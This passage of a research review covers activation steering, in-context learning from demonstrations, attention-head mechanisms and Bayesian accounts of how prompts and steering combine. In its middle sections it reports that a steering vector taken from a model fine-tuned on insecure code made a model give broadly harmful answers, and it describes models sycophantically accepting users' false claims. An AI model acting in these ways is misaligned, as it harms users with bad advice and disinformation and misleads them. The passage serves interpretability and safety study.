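The researchers tested these predictions on 11 real language models, using 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. As steering strength increased, the share of answers showing the concept usually followed an S-curve, but in some cases punctuation dominated the output instead. Prediction error on web text rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at extreme strengths, where the output no longer depended on the prompt.

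When the added vector is very large, the prompt stops mattering because the model normalises its activations. In the two-number example, the activations (1, 4) and (5, −2) point about 98° apart. Adding 100v turns them into (301, 104) and (305, 98), which are about 1° apart. Normalisation then rescales both to the same length, so the later layers receive almost identical inputs.

The range of useful steering strengths can be narrow. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a 3-billion-weight Qwen model answered 60 messages that called for acknowledgement instead of feedback. It responded appropriately 65% of the time without steering, 82% at a strength of 0.5 and 98% at a strength of 1. At 1.5, its text became incoherent. A strength of 1 meant adding a vector as long as the layer's average activation, so this result is not evidence that small changes have large effects.

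Because of the ceiling, a vector's effect per unit of strength varies with the strength used. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that the responses it measured were not proportional to strength, and warns that comparisons based on slopes depend on the strengths chosen.

### Why the layer matters

A steering vector works best at layers where the model is already using the information the vector changes. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) tested this on problems that combine several inputs, such as problems about months. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, vectors for an intermediate result worked in middle layers such as layer 15, and vectors for the final result worked in later layers such as layer 22. Other experiments on the same models had found that each kind of information affected the answer at about the depth where its vectors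 worked.

Steering towards a broad trait usually works best in the middle or later layers. In early layers, the model may not yet have combined the words into something as abstract as tone. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that strong steering at early layers also made a few tokens dominate, but those tokens were less related to the concept. Near the end, few layers remain to turn the change into different content, so steering there mainly makes particular words more likely.

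### Inputs that move the wrong way

Even a well-placed vector doesn't work on every input. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using questions with two possible answers. On average, the vectors made the desired answer more likely relative to the other one, but on about a third of the questions they made it less likely. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

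An average can hide such disagreement. Suppose four pairs of contrasting texts have the activation differences (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 0) and (2, 0). Their mean is (2, 0), and all four point in roughly that direction. The differences (5, 2), (−2, 1), (4, −4) and (1, 1) have the same mean, but (−2, 1) points in roughly the opposite direction. Both sets produce the same steering vector, although the second gives much less reason to expect it to work on a new input. Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences agreed with their average, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were clearly separated along the direction of that average.

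The one-third figure includes shifts too small to change the answer, so outright reversals must be rarer. It also comes from a single model, released in 2023, but the problem isn't confined to that model. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering tended to be inconsistent on the same behaviours in two models, which suggests the cause lies partly in the behaviour or in the examples used to define it.

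### Information that can be read but not steered

Liang and colleagues found a more complete failure in a second task, which was to identify how two parts of a sketch are related, such as parallel or tangent. Linear classifiers trained on the activations of eight language models scored between 0.68 and 0.73, while the models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Random guessing among the eight options would score about 0.13.

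In three of these models, the researchers tried to steer answers from "no constraint" to "parallel" with difference-of-means vectors. At the highest strength, these vectors produced the intended change in at most 7% of cases, compared with up to 8.2% for random vectors of the same length. Fine-tuning the models with LoRA on 400 examples instead raised scores from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70.

The steering test was limited to vectors of length 8 or less, which may be short compared with the activations, and to one change of relation. These three models also answered at close to chance before steering, so they may have had no working mechanism for using the information to answer. Fine-tuning could have created one, whereas steering can only use mechanisms the model already has.

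The gap between reading and steering is smaller in studies of truthfulness. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews two such studies, from 2023 and 2024. In both, the difference of means steered the model better than the direction a trained classifier used to tell true statements from false ones.

A likely reason is that a classifier also uses directions that cancel noise. Suppose true and false statements differ by (1, 0) on average, but both groups vary widely along (1, 1). The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the shared variation. Its direction is therefore (1, −1), which is 45° away from the average difference between the groups.

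### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Asking a model to be cheerful is much simpler than editing its activations, so steering has to offer some advantage over prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing steering with prompting and fine-tuning. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using a similar set of 500 concepts but measuring many more side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, bias and truthfulness.

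The table gives some of their results for the smaller model, which has 2 billion weights. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the request and how fluent it was. The last column is the share of the overall improvement in English that remained when the prompts were in other languages.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept |
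|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| A-PSR (learned steering) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR adds learned vectors at every layer and adjusts their strength for each token. It expressed the concepts more clearly than prompting did, but had greater side effects. Across both models, every steering method that beat prompting on concept expression had a larger combined loss on the other measures. The simple difference of means did much worse than prompting in every column.

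The comparison somewhat favours prompting, because the concepts can all be described in a few words, which isn't true of everything a developer might want to control. The researchers also applied the single-layer methods at layer 20 in both models, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model's 26 layers and may be too late for the difference of means. Some loss of relevance is unavoidable, because the models must work a concept into answers to unrelated requests.

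Steering sometimes works better than prompting. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* found that its own steering method beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models it tested. Prompting was again strongest on AxBench, which mostly tests topics.

Steering can have substantial side effects. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which strong steering reduced a model's performance about as much as halving the computation used to train it would. Yang and colleagues found that some weak vectors slightly improved scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. These side effects therefore depend on what else the direction contains, like the informality in the two-number example, and are not just general damage.

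### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow source

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding a vector to a model's activations can cause the same effect without changing its weights. The vector was the average difference between the activations of a model fine-tuned on insecure code and those of the original model on the same programming requests. It produced harmful answers in all 16 categories tested, from bad financial advice to disinformation. These answers were more coherent and contained less stray code than those of the fine-tuned model. Misbehaviour increased with the vector's strength at first, then decreased as the text degenerated.

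Other vectors built for a narrow purpose may not have such broad effects. This one came from a model that fine-tuning had already made broadly misaligned, so it may simply have transferred that misalignment. Cao and colleagues note that an earlier study of other steering vectors found that their effects spread little from one area to another. Their own result still shows that adding a fixed vector to the activations can reproduce much of what fine-tuning changed.

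### Does the model itself use the direction?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes steering as identifying a "control handle", a direction that can be used to change the model's behaviour. Steering doesn't establish whether the model normally uses that direction to represent cheerfulness or honesty, partly because many other directions would have worked as well.

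To first order, every vector with the same value of g·v has the same effect on the trait. If two vectors of equal length each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with g and are otherwise unrelated, they steer equally well, although their similarity to each other is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. As many as 11 vectors could each have a similarity of 0.3 with g and all be perpendicular to one another. Braun and colleagues saw something like this when they built vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors performed about equally well, but the similarity between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that different methods for imitating the effect of a prompt learned very different vectors, even at layers where the resulting activations closely matched those the prompt produced.

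*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that many different vectors produce the same output, but its own logit measurements show that the outputs differed. In its main test, adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector barely changed how formal, polite or truthful a classifier judged the text to be. Yet for formality in Qwen2.5-3B, steering moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them by another 40.9.

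Adding a perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one, which the paper counts as evidence of equivalence. However, a replacement removes one vector and adds another, so even if the model responded equally to every direction, the addition would have only about 0.71 (1/√2) times the effect of the replacement. The measured ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73. The ratios for Llama were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, but the added vector still changed the logits considerably. The experiment therefore shows only that many vectors have a similar effect on one trait, while their other effects can differ.

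The effect also depends on the vector's direction. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), adding vectors of up to a quarter of the typical activation length along a direction for correctness changed the outcome by 9.1 percentage points on 617 questions. A random direction changed it by −0.8 points and a perpendicular one by −0.3, neither distinguishable from zero. This fits the classifier results above, because a random vector has little effect on the trait alone and so also changes little when added to a vector that works.

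Removing a direction from a model's activations tests whether the model's replies depend on it. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) studied a direction that separates cases where a model agrees with a request from cases where it disagrees. Steering along this direction changed the models' replies, but removing it did not. Either the models store the information elsewhere too, or they respond to the direction without depending on it. Steering changed replies when the wording of the request made the model's own judgement relevant, but not when the request was to argue against that judgement.

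The Assistant Axis has stronger support, because ordinary conversations move models along it. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed near the assistant end when discussing code but drifted away from it in emotional or philosophical conversations. The further a role had moved a model from that end, the more often it answered a later harmful request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Capping reduced harmful answers by moving activations back only as far as a position already typical of the assistant. Position on the axis doesn't fully explain harmful answers, since models playing demons gave them more often than models playing angels, although both roles are about equally far from the assistant.

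## Examples placed in the prompt

Steering requires access to a model's activations, but in-context learning needs only a prompt, in which a few solved examples, or demonstrations, can give a frozen model a task it has never seen. In the following prompt, the labels "foo" and "bar" have no meaning of their own:

- The soup was cold → bar
- We danced until midnight → foo
- The dessert was perfect →

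The two demonstrations fit at least two rules. "Bar" could mark unpleasant sentences or sentences about food, and the two rules give different answers for the dessert. A third demonstration, "The train was late → bar", fits only the first rule and makes "foo" the right answer. If its label were "foo" instead, only the food rule would fit, and the right answer would be "bar".

A good model should therefore respond strongly to that one label, but not to the order of the demonstrations or the character that separates them. But in experiments, models have often responded to order and separators, and have sometimes barely responded to the labels.

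### Correct and incorrect labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, 2022) replaced the labels of the examples in the prompt with random ones. Accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell in any of 12 models, including GPT-3. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

A likely reason is that ordinary labels such as "positive" already provide much of the information the model needs. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, separated the influence of the demonstrations from that of the labels' meanings by running the same prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and with those labels swapped. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the label that fits the demonstrations minus that of the other label. In Qwen3-4B, the average margin was 5.40 with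 the normal labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones. Half the sum, about 2.9, is the influence of the demonstrations, and half the difference, about 2.5, is the influence of the labels' meanings.

With random labels, the demonstrations would favour neither answer on average, but the 2.5 from the labels' meaning would remain, making the right label about 12 times as likely as the wrong one. With "foo" and "bar", random labels would leave the model's accuracy at chance. Larger models also follow the demonstrations more closely when these conflict with the labels' meaning. The margin with swapped labels rose from −0.03 in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 1.05 in one with 8 billion.

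### Order in early models

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others. Changing only the order of the four reviews could raise its accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

They traced much of this to two biases, one towards labels that appeared often in the prompt and one towards labels near its end. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. A single demonstration could lower accuracy because the model tended to repeat its label. On a task with 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one.

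Zhao and colleagues measured these biases by replacing the new review with "N/A". With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% for this input. They then corrected for the bias by dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A", so a review with a 60% chance of being positive would count as negative. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made it more stable.

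Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that accuracy still varied widely between orders after this correction. They tested all 24 orders of four demonstrations and found no order that was good for every model. One order gave 88.7% accuracy in the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% in the next largest. Across the orders, performance in one size of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05 with performance in another. This suggests that a bias shared by all models, such as a preference for the last label, is not the only cause, since the same orders should then have worked well in each.

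### Order compared with the choice of examples

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the effect of example order on accuracy with the effect of example choice. They tested 15 models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Gemma-3-27B and GPT-5 Nano. For each task they drew ten sets of examples, arranged each set in ten orders and scored every prompt on the same 500 questions. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1.97 percentage points across orders of the same set, and 2.25 points across different sets in the same order.

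The comparison probably understates the effect of order. "The same order" has little meaning when the examples differ, so replacing them also changes any effect of their arrangement. If no order is consistently better across sets, subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points for the choice of examples alone.

The order of the examples must push many answers in the same direction, as a bias towards recent labels would. A standard deviation of 1.97 points is about 10 questions in 500. If the answers changed independently at random, nearly 400 of the 500 would have to be coin flips to produce that much variation.

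This effect is much smaller than the 39-point range Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. With a standard deviation of 2 points across 24 orders, the best and worst orders would typically be about 8 points apart. But the GPT-3 range is an extreme case from a single model.

Choosing a good order still helps. *PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) searched for good orders on five classification tasks with Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy was 2.4 to 3.2 points higher than a baseline without the search, and the gain was about as large with 32 demonstrations as with four. With 32 demonstrations, the gain ranged from 0.5 points on film reviews to 7.5 on telling subjective sentences from objective ones. But good orders may not carry over to other tasks. Li and colleagues found that the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another.

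### A single separating character

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between demonstrations, trying 30 options such as a comma, a hash sign and a line break. The table gives the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
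| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% | 33.7% | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% | 41.5% | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% | 30.8% | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 33.0% | 45.6 |

The GPT-4o figure depends mostly on one separator, the question mark, which alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The model's average over all 30 separators was 69.3%. A question mark can't have removed the model's knowledge of the answers, so the model may have replied in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. The same problem inflated some of the earlier results on prompt format. The effect also varies by test. On a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's best and worst separators were only 1.8 points apart.

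Using a larger model or more examples did not reliably solve the problem. On a test of common sense, the difference was 40 points for the 70-billion-weight Llama and 29 for the smaller one. With anonymous labels such as "class_00", the smaller Llama's accuracy on a banking task could be 20% with spaces between examples and 80% with line breaks. This gap remained large as the number of examples rose from two to ten.

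Naming the separator in the prompt helped more, raising Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU score across all separators from 49.7% to 63.9%. The separator may therefore matter because it helps the model detect where one example ends and the next begins. When Llama-3.1-8B had to look up an entry in a list, its attention score for the right entry was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces. This is only a correlation, because the experimenters did not change the attention directly.

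### Hundreds of examples

Adding demonstrations can make their order less important, but only for some tasks. Earlier studies had found this in classification, and *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed it with up to 128 demonstrations. The paper also found that for mathematics and detective stories, where each demonstration included worked reasoning, the standard deviation across five random orders grew as demonstrations were added. This happened in both Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B, which can reason before it answers.

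One proposed explanation for the result is that models learn from worked solutions in sequence, as a student would from a course. Length could also explain it. One worked geometry solution is about 30 times as long as an example from the banking task, so rearranging 128 solutions moves information across a much longer text. Padding the classification examples to the same length would help separate these explanations.

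Extra examples can improve accuracy enough to justify the instability. Going from 16 to 128 examples raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry from 66.2% to 73.1%. But extra worked examples sometimes lowered accuracy in Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason before answering.

It is unclear whether the strongest current models are still sensitive to the order of examples. Li and colleagues tested only the smallest version of GPT-5, and its accuracy varied more with order (2.3 points) than with the choice of examples (2.0 points).

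### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Dr Okafor" and later "Dr", the head attends from the second "Dr" to "Okafor", the token after the first "Dr", and makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. Researchers find such heads by repeating a sequence of random tokens and measuring how much each token in the second copy attends to the token that followed its first occurrence.

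In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads in attention-only models with one to three layers. The heads appeared during training just as the models became better at using earlier text to predict later tokens, and removing the heads weakened this ability.

Copying what followed an exact match can't solve the dessert example, because the new sentence hasn't appeared before. Gao and Gao found heads that match the class of a sentence instead of its exact tokens. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using two classes and up to 12 demonstrations. The process has three steps:

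1. At each label, heads in the middle layers write the class of the preceding sentence into the residual stream.
2. At the end of the prompt, the model computes the class of the new sentence.
3. About 90 later heads in Qwen, called readers, compare this class with the stored ones and copy the labels that match.

Removing 20 reader heads from Qwen lowered the margin by 0.74, whereas removing 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. The researchers also transferred activations between pairs of prompts that differed in only one respect. If the labels differed, the effect passed through the values that attention copies, but if the class of a demonstration's sentence differed, it passed through the keys that attention uses to find a match.

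The readers also favour recent labels, giving the last label about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first, other things being equal. Another two dozen heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, work against the most recent label. Removing the brakes nearly tripled the average margin but left the model favouring whichever label came last. Even with all the heads in place, rearranging the demonstrations changed the margin by more than 1 on half of the prompts.

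### Why one example of each label is often too few

The same study helps explain why the number of demonstrations matters. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. The jump depends on repetition because early heads detect whether any label has appeared twice, which helps switch on the readers.

A reader's total attention to the matching labels is roughly

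n e^L / (n e^L + (N − n) + c)

Here N is the number of demonstrations, n is the number that match the new sentence's class, and L measures how strongly the head favors a match. The constant c is the combined weight of everything else, especially the first token in the prompt, which receives these heads' unused attention. If N = 4, n = 2 and L = 2, a head with c = 5 gives the matching labels 68% of its attention, and one with c = 150 gives them 9%. A repeated label mainly lowers c, and a 30-fold change is within the range that Gao and Gao measured in the strongest readers.

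They also found a direction in the residual stream that signals repetition. Adding it to the residual stream on prompts with no repeated label raised the margin by 0.95 to 1.75 in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion weights. At the same strength, the effect in the 4-billion-weight model was smaller and uncertain.

The formula failed when the number of demonstrations rose from 12 to 18, because each head's total attention to the matching labels stayed almost fixed. One head's attention to the matching labels totaled 18% when there were six and 19% when there were nine, so the share per label fell from 3% to about 2%. If this continues in longer prompts, it could be one reason the position of any single example matters less in classification with many demonstrations.

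### Function vectors

In some tasks, a model can compress the demonstrations into a single activation, called a task vector or function vector, that works in another prompt. For example, several pairs such as "hot → cold" might produce a vector for "give the opposite". Inserting that vector into a prompt without demonstrations would make the model continue "fast →" with "slow". It works like a steering vector, but represents a task instead of a trait.

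Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, looked for the attention heads that carry these vectors in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the labels in other prompts to hide the task, and replaced the head's output with its average. The more this restored the right answer, the higher the head's function-vector score.

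Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from demonstrations. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with over a billion weights, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. When they instead measured how much earlier text improved the prediction of later tokens, induction heads usually mattered more. This explains much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues, who had used that measure.

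Many function-vector heads started training as induction heads, but the reverse never happened. The test for induction uses repeated random tokens, so it could miss heads that match by meaning, as Gao and Gao's readers do. Some of the heads that Yin and Steinhardt classify as function-vector heads might therefore be doing a kind of induction.

The balance may also depend on how a model gets its depth. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with models that run the same layers repeatedly or copy layers during training. Removing the strongest induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the models that reuse layers.

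### Steps that resemble gradient descent

Another account holds that the forward pass itself can carry out a learning algorithm. Suppose the demonstrations are number pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the task is to learn w in y = wx. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from w = 0 with step size η, gives after one step

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a new x is

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢx)

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with η = 0.2, w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, and the prediction for x = 3 is 6. An attention head without softmax can do the same calculation if its keys are the xᵢ, its values are the yᵢ and its query is x. The model's weights stay fixed, and w exists only implicitly in the activations.

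*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes experiments by Garg and colleagues in which small transformers trained on synthetic tasks learned linear functions, small neural networks and decision trees from examples in the prompt, about as well as methods designed for each task. Other researchers showed that for linear regression, the attention calculation in such models can be read as gradient descent or a related method. This evidence mainly shows that the transformers' results and calculations match those of known methods, and it is weaker than the evidence from interventions on attention heads in language models.

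Gao and Gao found a lookup in their three language models, and nothing resembling a gradient step. A single gradient step is similar to a lookup, because its prediction is also a sum of labels weighted by how similar each example is to the new input. Repeated steps would be easier to distinguish from a lookup, since each one has to compute the remaining error on the examples and correct for it. An experimenter could look for that error in the activations and change it to see whether the final answer shifts as gradient descent predicts.

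### Why order matters under causal attention

In causal attention, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. If demonstration A comes before B, the activations for B can depend on A, but the activations for A can't depend on B. Swapping them reverses this, even though the final token can attend to both in either order. The model also has information about each token's position, so order can affect its response in a second way.

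Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested the effect of causal attention on reading-comprehension questions with four answer options. They moved the passage rather than demonstrations, but the same restriction applies. In 21 models with up to 9 billion weights, average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came last. With the passage last, the model processes the options before the passage, and accuracy was nearly the same as with no passage.

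Three interventions support this explanation:

- **Removing attention:** With the passage first, the experimenters stopped the options from attending to it. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%.
- **Replacing activations:** With the passage last, they replaced the options' activations in the middle and later layers with those from the passage-first version. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points.
- **Repeating the options:** Adding a second copy of the options after the passage, which requires no access to activations, raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

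The replacement is the best evidence, because it restores only the information that the options were missing and closes about 40% of the gap. Removing attention provides less clear evidence, because it left accuracy 12 points below the passage-last version. The intervention must therefore have done more than reproduce the effect of order, perhaps by creating activations that the later layers don't normally receive.

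Having the model reason step by step cut the gap from 14.7 points to 7.5. The reasoning comes after the whole prompt, so its tokens can attend to both the passage and the options. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments by Youn and colleagues in which prompting and formatting could not reliably make a model ignore order, so the researchers had to change how it handles position.

### When a response to context is justified

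Bayesian accounts of in-context learning treat the prompt as evidence, which gives a way to separate useful sensitivity from harmful sensitivity. Changing a label in the dessert example changes the evidence about the rule, so the answer should change too, but shuffling independent examples leaves the evidence the same, so any change in the answer is an error. Ignoring labels can therefore be as much a failure as responding to their order.

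A preference for recent information is less clearly a flaw outside lists of independent examples. In an ordinary document, a later statement often corrects an earlier one, so the preference can be useful. It is even harder to decide how much a model should believe a person who disagrees with it.

Factual sycophancy is a model's tendency to accept a user's mistaken belief over an answer it would otherwise give. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that this happens largely because models give too much weight to a claim in the prompt, whoever makes it, whereas the usual explanation is that training rewards models for pleasing users. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer.

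The models accepted the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert, than when it came from the user. Acceptance also rose with the source's stated accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its reply made little difference, which is evidence against the explanation that the models were simply seeking the user's approval. Approval may still play some part, because the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

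Models that resist users' claims also tend to resist good evidence. In a test where half of the claims were correct and would have fixed a mistake, Opus 5 accepted 21% of claims from users and 27% from trustworthy sources, while Sonnet 5 accepted 78% and 98%. Instructions that warned only about deferring to the user also made models less likely to accept claims from trustworthy sources.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether deference to users and acceptance of claims from credible sources share a cause in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model they set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, choosing ones that supported deference but mattered little for ordinary questions. Deference fell and general ability changed little, but the models also accepted fewer claims from credible sources, including correct ones. When the researchers chose weights using only claims from such sources,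 about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples reproduced 70% to 85% of the weights, so the two behaviours share only part of their mechanism.

The pruned models could still learn arbitrary labels from demonstrations about as well as before pruning. Learning what "foo" means from examples therefore seems to depend on different weights than accepting a correction does, even though both use information in the prompt.

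## When a prompt, an activation change and a weight change are interchangeable

A developer who wants a language model to sound more cheerful can put cheerful examples in the prompt, add a steering vector to the activations or fine-tune the weights. Whether these methods are interchangeable depends on what has to match. Researchers have tried to match how often a model gives a certain answer, the output of a single attention head, and the output of whole layers for one token at a time. Each kind of match requires different assumptions, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the others.

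### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, predict the joint effect of examples and steering with one formula. They treat the model as if it weighed two hypotheses: c, that it should answer as a certain persona, and c′, that it should not. Bayes' rule gives the odds of c after a prompt x:

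p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The prior odds, p(c)/p(c′), are the odds of c over c′ before the model receives any examples. The likelihood ratio, p(x | c)/p(x | c′), measures how much more probable the examples x are under c than under c′. Taking logarithms turns their product into a sum.

Suppose the prompt contains N examples that all fit the persona. In practice, later examples add less evidence than earlier ones, so the log of the likelihood ratio grows more slowly than N. If the nth example adds an amount proportional to n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, the log ratio grows roughly as N^(1−α). With α = 0.5, doubling the log ratio takes four times as many examples.

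The steering term comes from the linear representation hypothesis. If the log odds are a linear function of the activation, adding m times a steering vector changes them by a·m, where the constant a depends on how well the vector lines up with the concept. The change is the same for every prompt, so Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change to the prior. With b for the original log prior odds and γ for the strength of the evidence, the result is

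log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The probability of an answer that fits the persona is σ(log odds), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). (The preprint's version of this step has an extra minus sign, which would make examples lower the probability.)

Suppose a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5:

| Examples | No steering | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 9 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
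| 16 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 36 | 88% | 95% | 98% |

The persona becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This tipping point falls from 16 examples without steering to 9 at a strength of 1 and 4 at a strength of 2.

As with rounding errors, the same shift changes a probability most when it is near 50%. Steering at strength 2 adds 10 percentage points when the prompt has no examples and 38 when it has 16. Steering at strength 1 has the same effect as adding one example to an empty prompt, or seven examples to a prompt that already has nine.

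### The questionnaire experiments

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona has 1,000 statements, and the model answers yes or no to whether it would say each one. "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half. They put 0 to 128 answered questions in the prompt, varied the steering strength, and averaged the results over 100 random prompts for each combination. They fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each persona.

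For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. Predicted and measured tipping points had a correlation of 0.97. Qwen and Gemma models gave similar results, as did Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The formula also worked on a task with three possible answers, where the examples taught the model to use sentiment labels with their meanings swapped (0.96). It did less well on traits the model already favoured, such as an interest in science (0.87).

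These correlations are easier to achieve than they look because many of the strengths were only 0.1 apart, so a left-out strength usually had close neighbours in the fitted data. The test therefore shows that the formula can interpolate between measured strengths, but not that it can predict results for a new persona without fresh measurements.

The good fit doesn't show that the model performs Bayesian inference either, because an ordinary logistic regression on m and N^(1−α) has exactly the same formula. Additivity doesn't show that steering changes the prior, since extra evidence would add to the log odds in the same way.

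Prompts with conflicting examples would test the theory better, because every example in the persona experiments fitted the persona. If 4 of 16 examples contradicted it, the theory would predict 16^(−0.5) × (12 − 4) = 2 units of evidence in the worked example, instead of 4. This prediction would not depend on where those four examples appeared in the prompt, although earlier experiments found that models often favour recent labels.

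Averaging over prompts hides such effects. If half the prompts switched abruptly at 4 examples and half at 36, the average would stay near 50% between those points, even though no single prompt behaved that way. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than raw data.

Steering also worked only at moderate strengths, and usually in only one or a few layers. It had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini. The expected S-curve held for strengths up to 3 in either direction for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and up to 1.5 for the two nihilist personas. At much larger strengths the answers approached 50%, even after many examples.

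*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes beyond the linear range, scaling each change up and down in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. With all three methods, the log odds of the intended answer changed linearly at first, then bent, then levelled off. The paper suggests that the bend occurs because large changes push activations away from the states the later layers can process. Its formula accounted for more than 95% of the variation in most settings, but it uses nine adjustable constants to fit a smooth curve, so the fit is weak evidence for that explanation.

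Methods whose curves have the same shape can also differ greatly in the size of their effect. On a psychopathy questionnaire where the unaltered models scored 50%, difference-of-means vectors raised the score to only 53% and 55%, while trained vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes raised it to between 88% and 100%.

### Standing in for a prompt token

Two interventions that give an answer the same probability may work through different computations. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) examined when adding a vector to an existing token has the same effect on a single attention head's output as adding a new token to the prompt.

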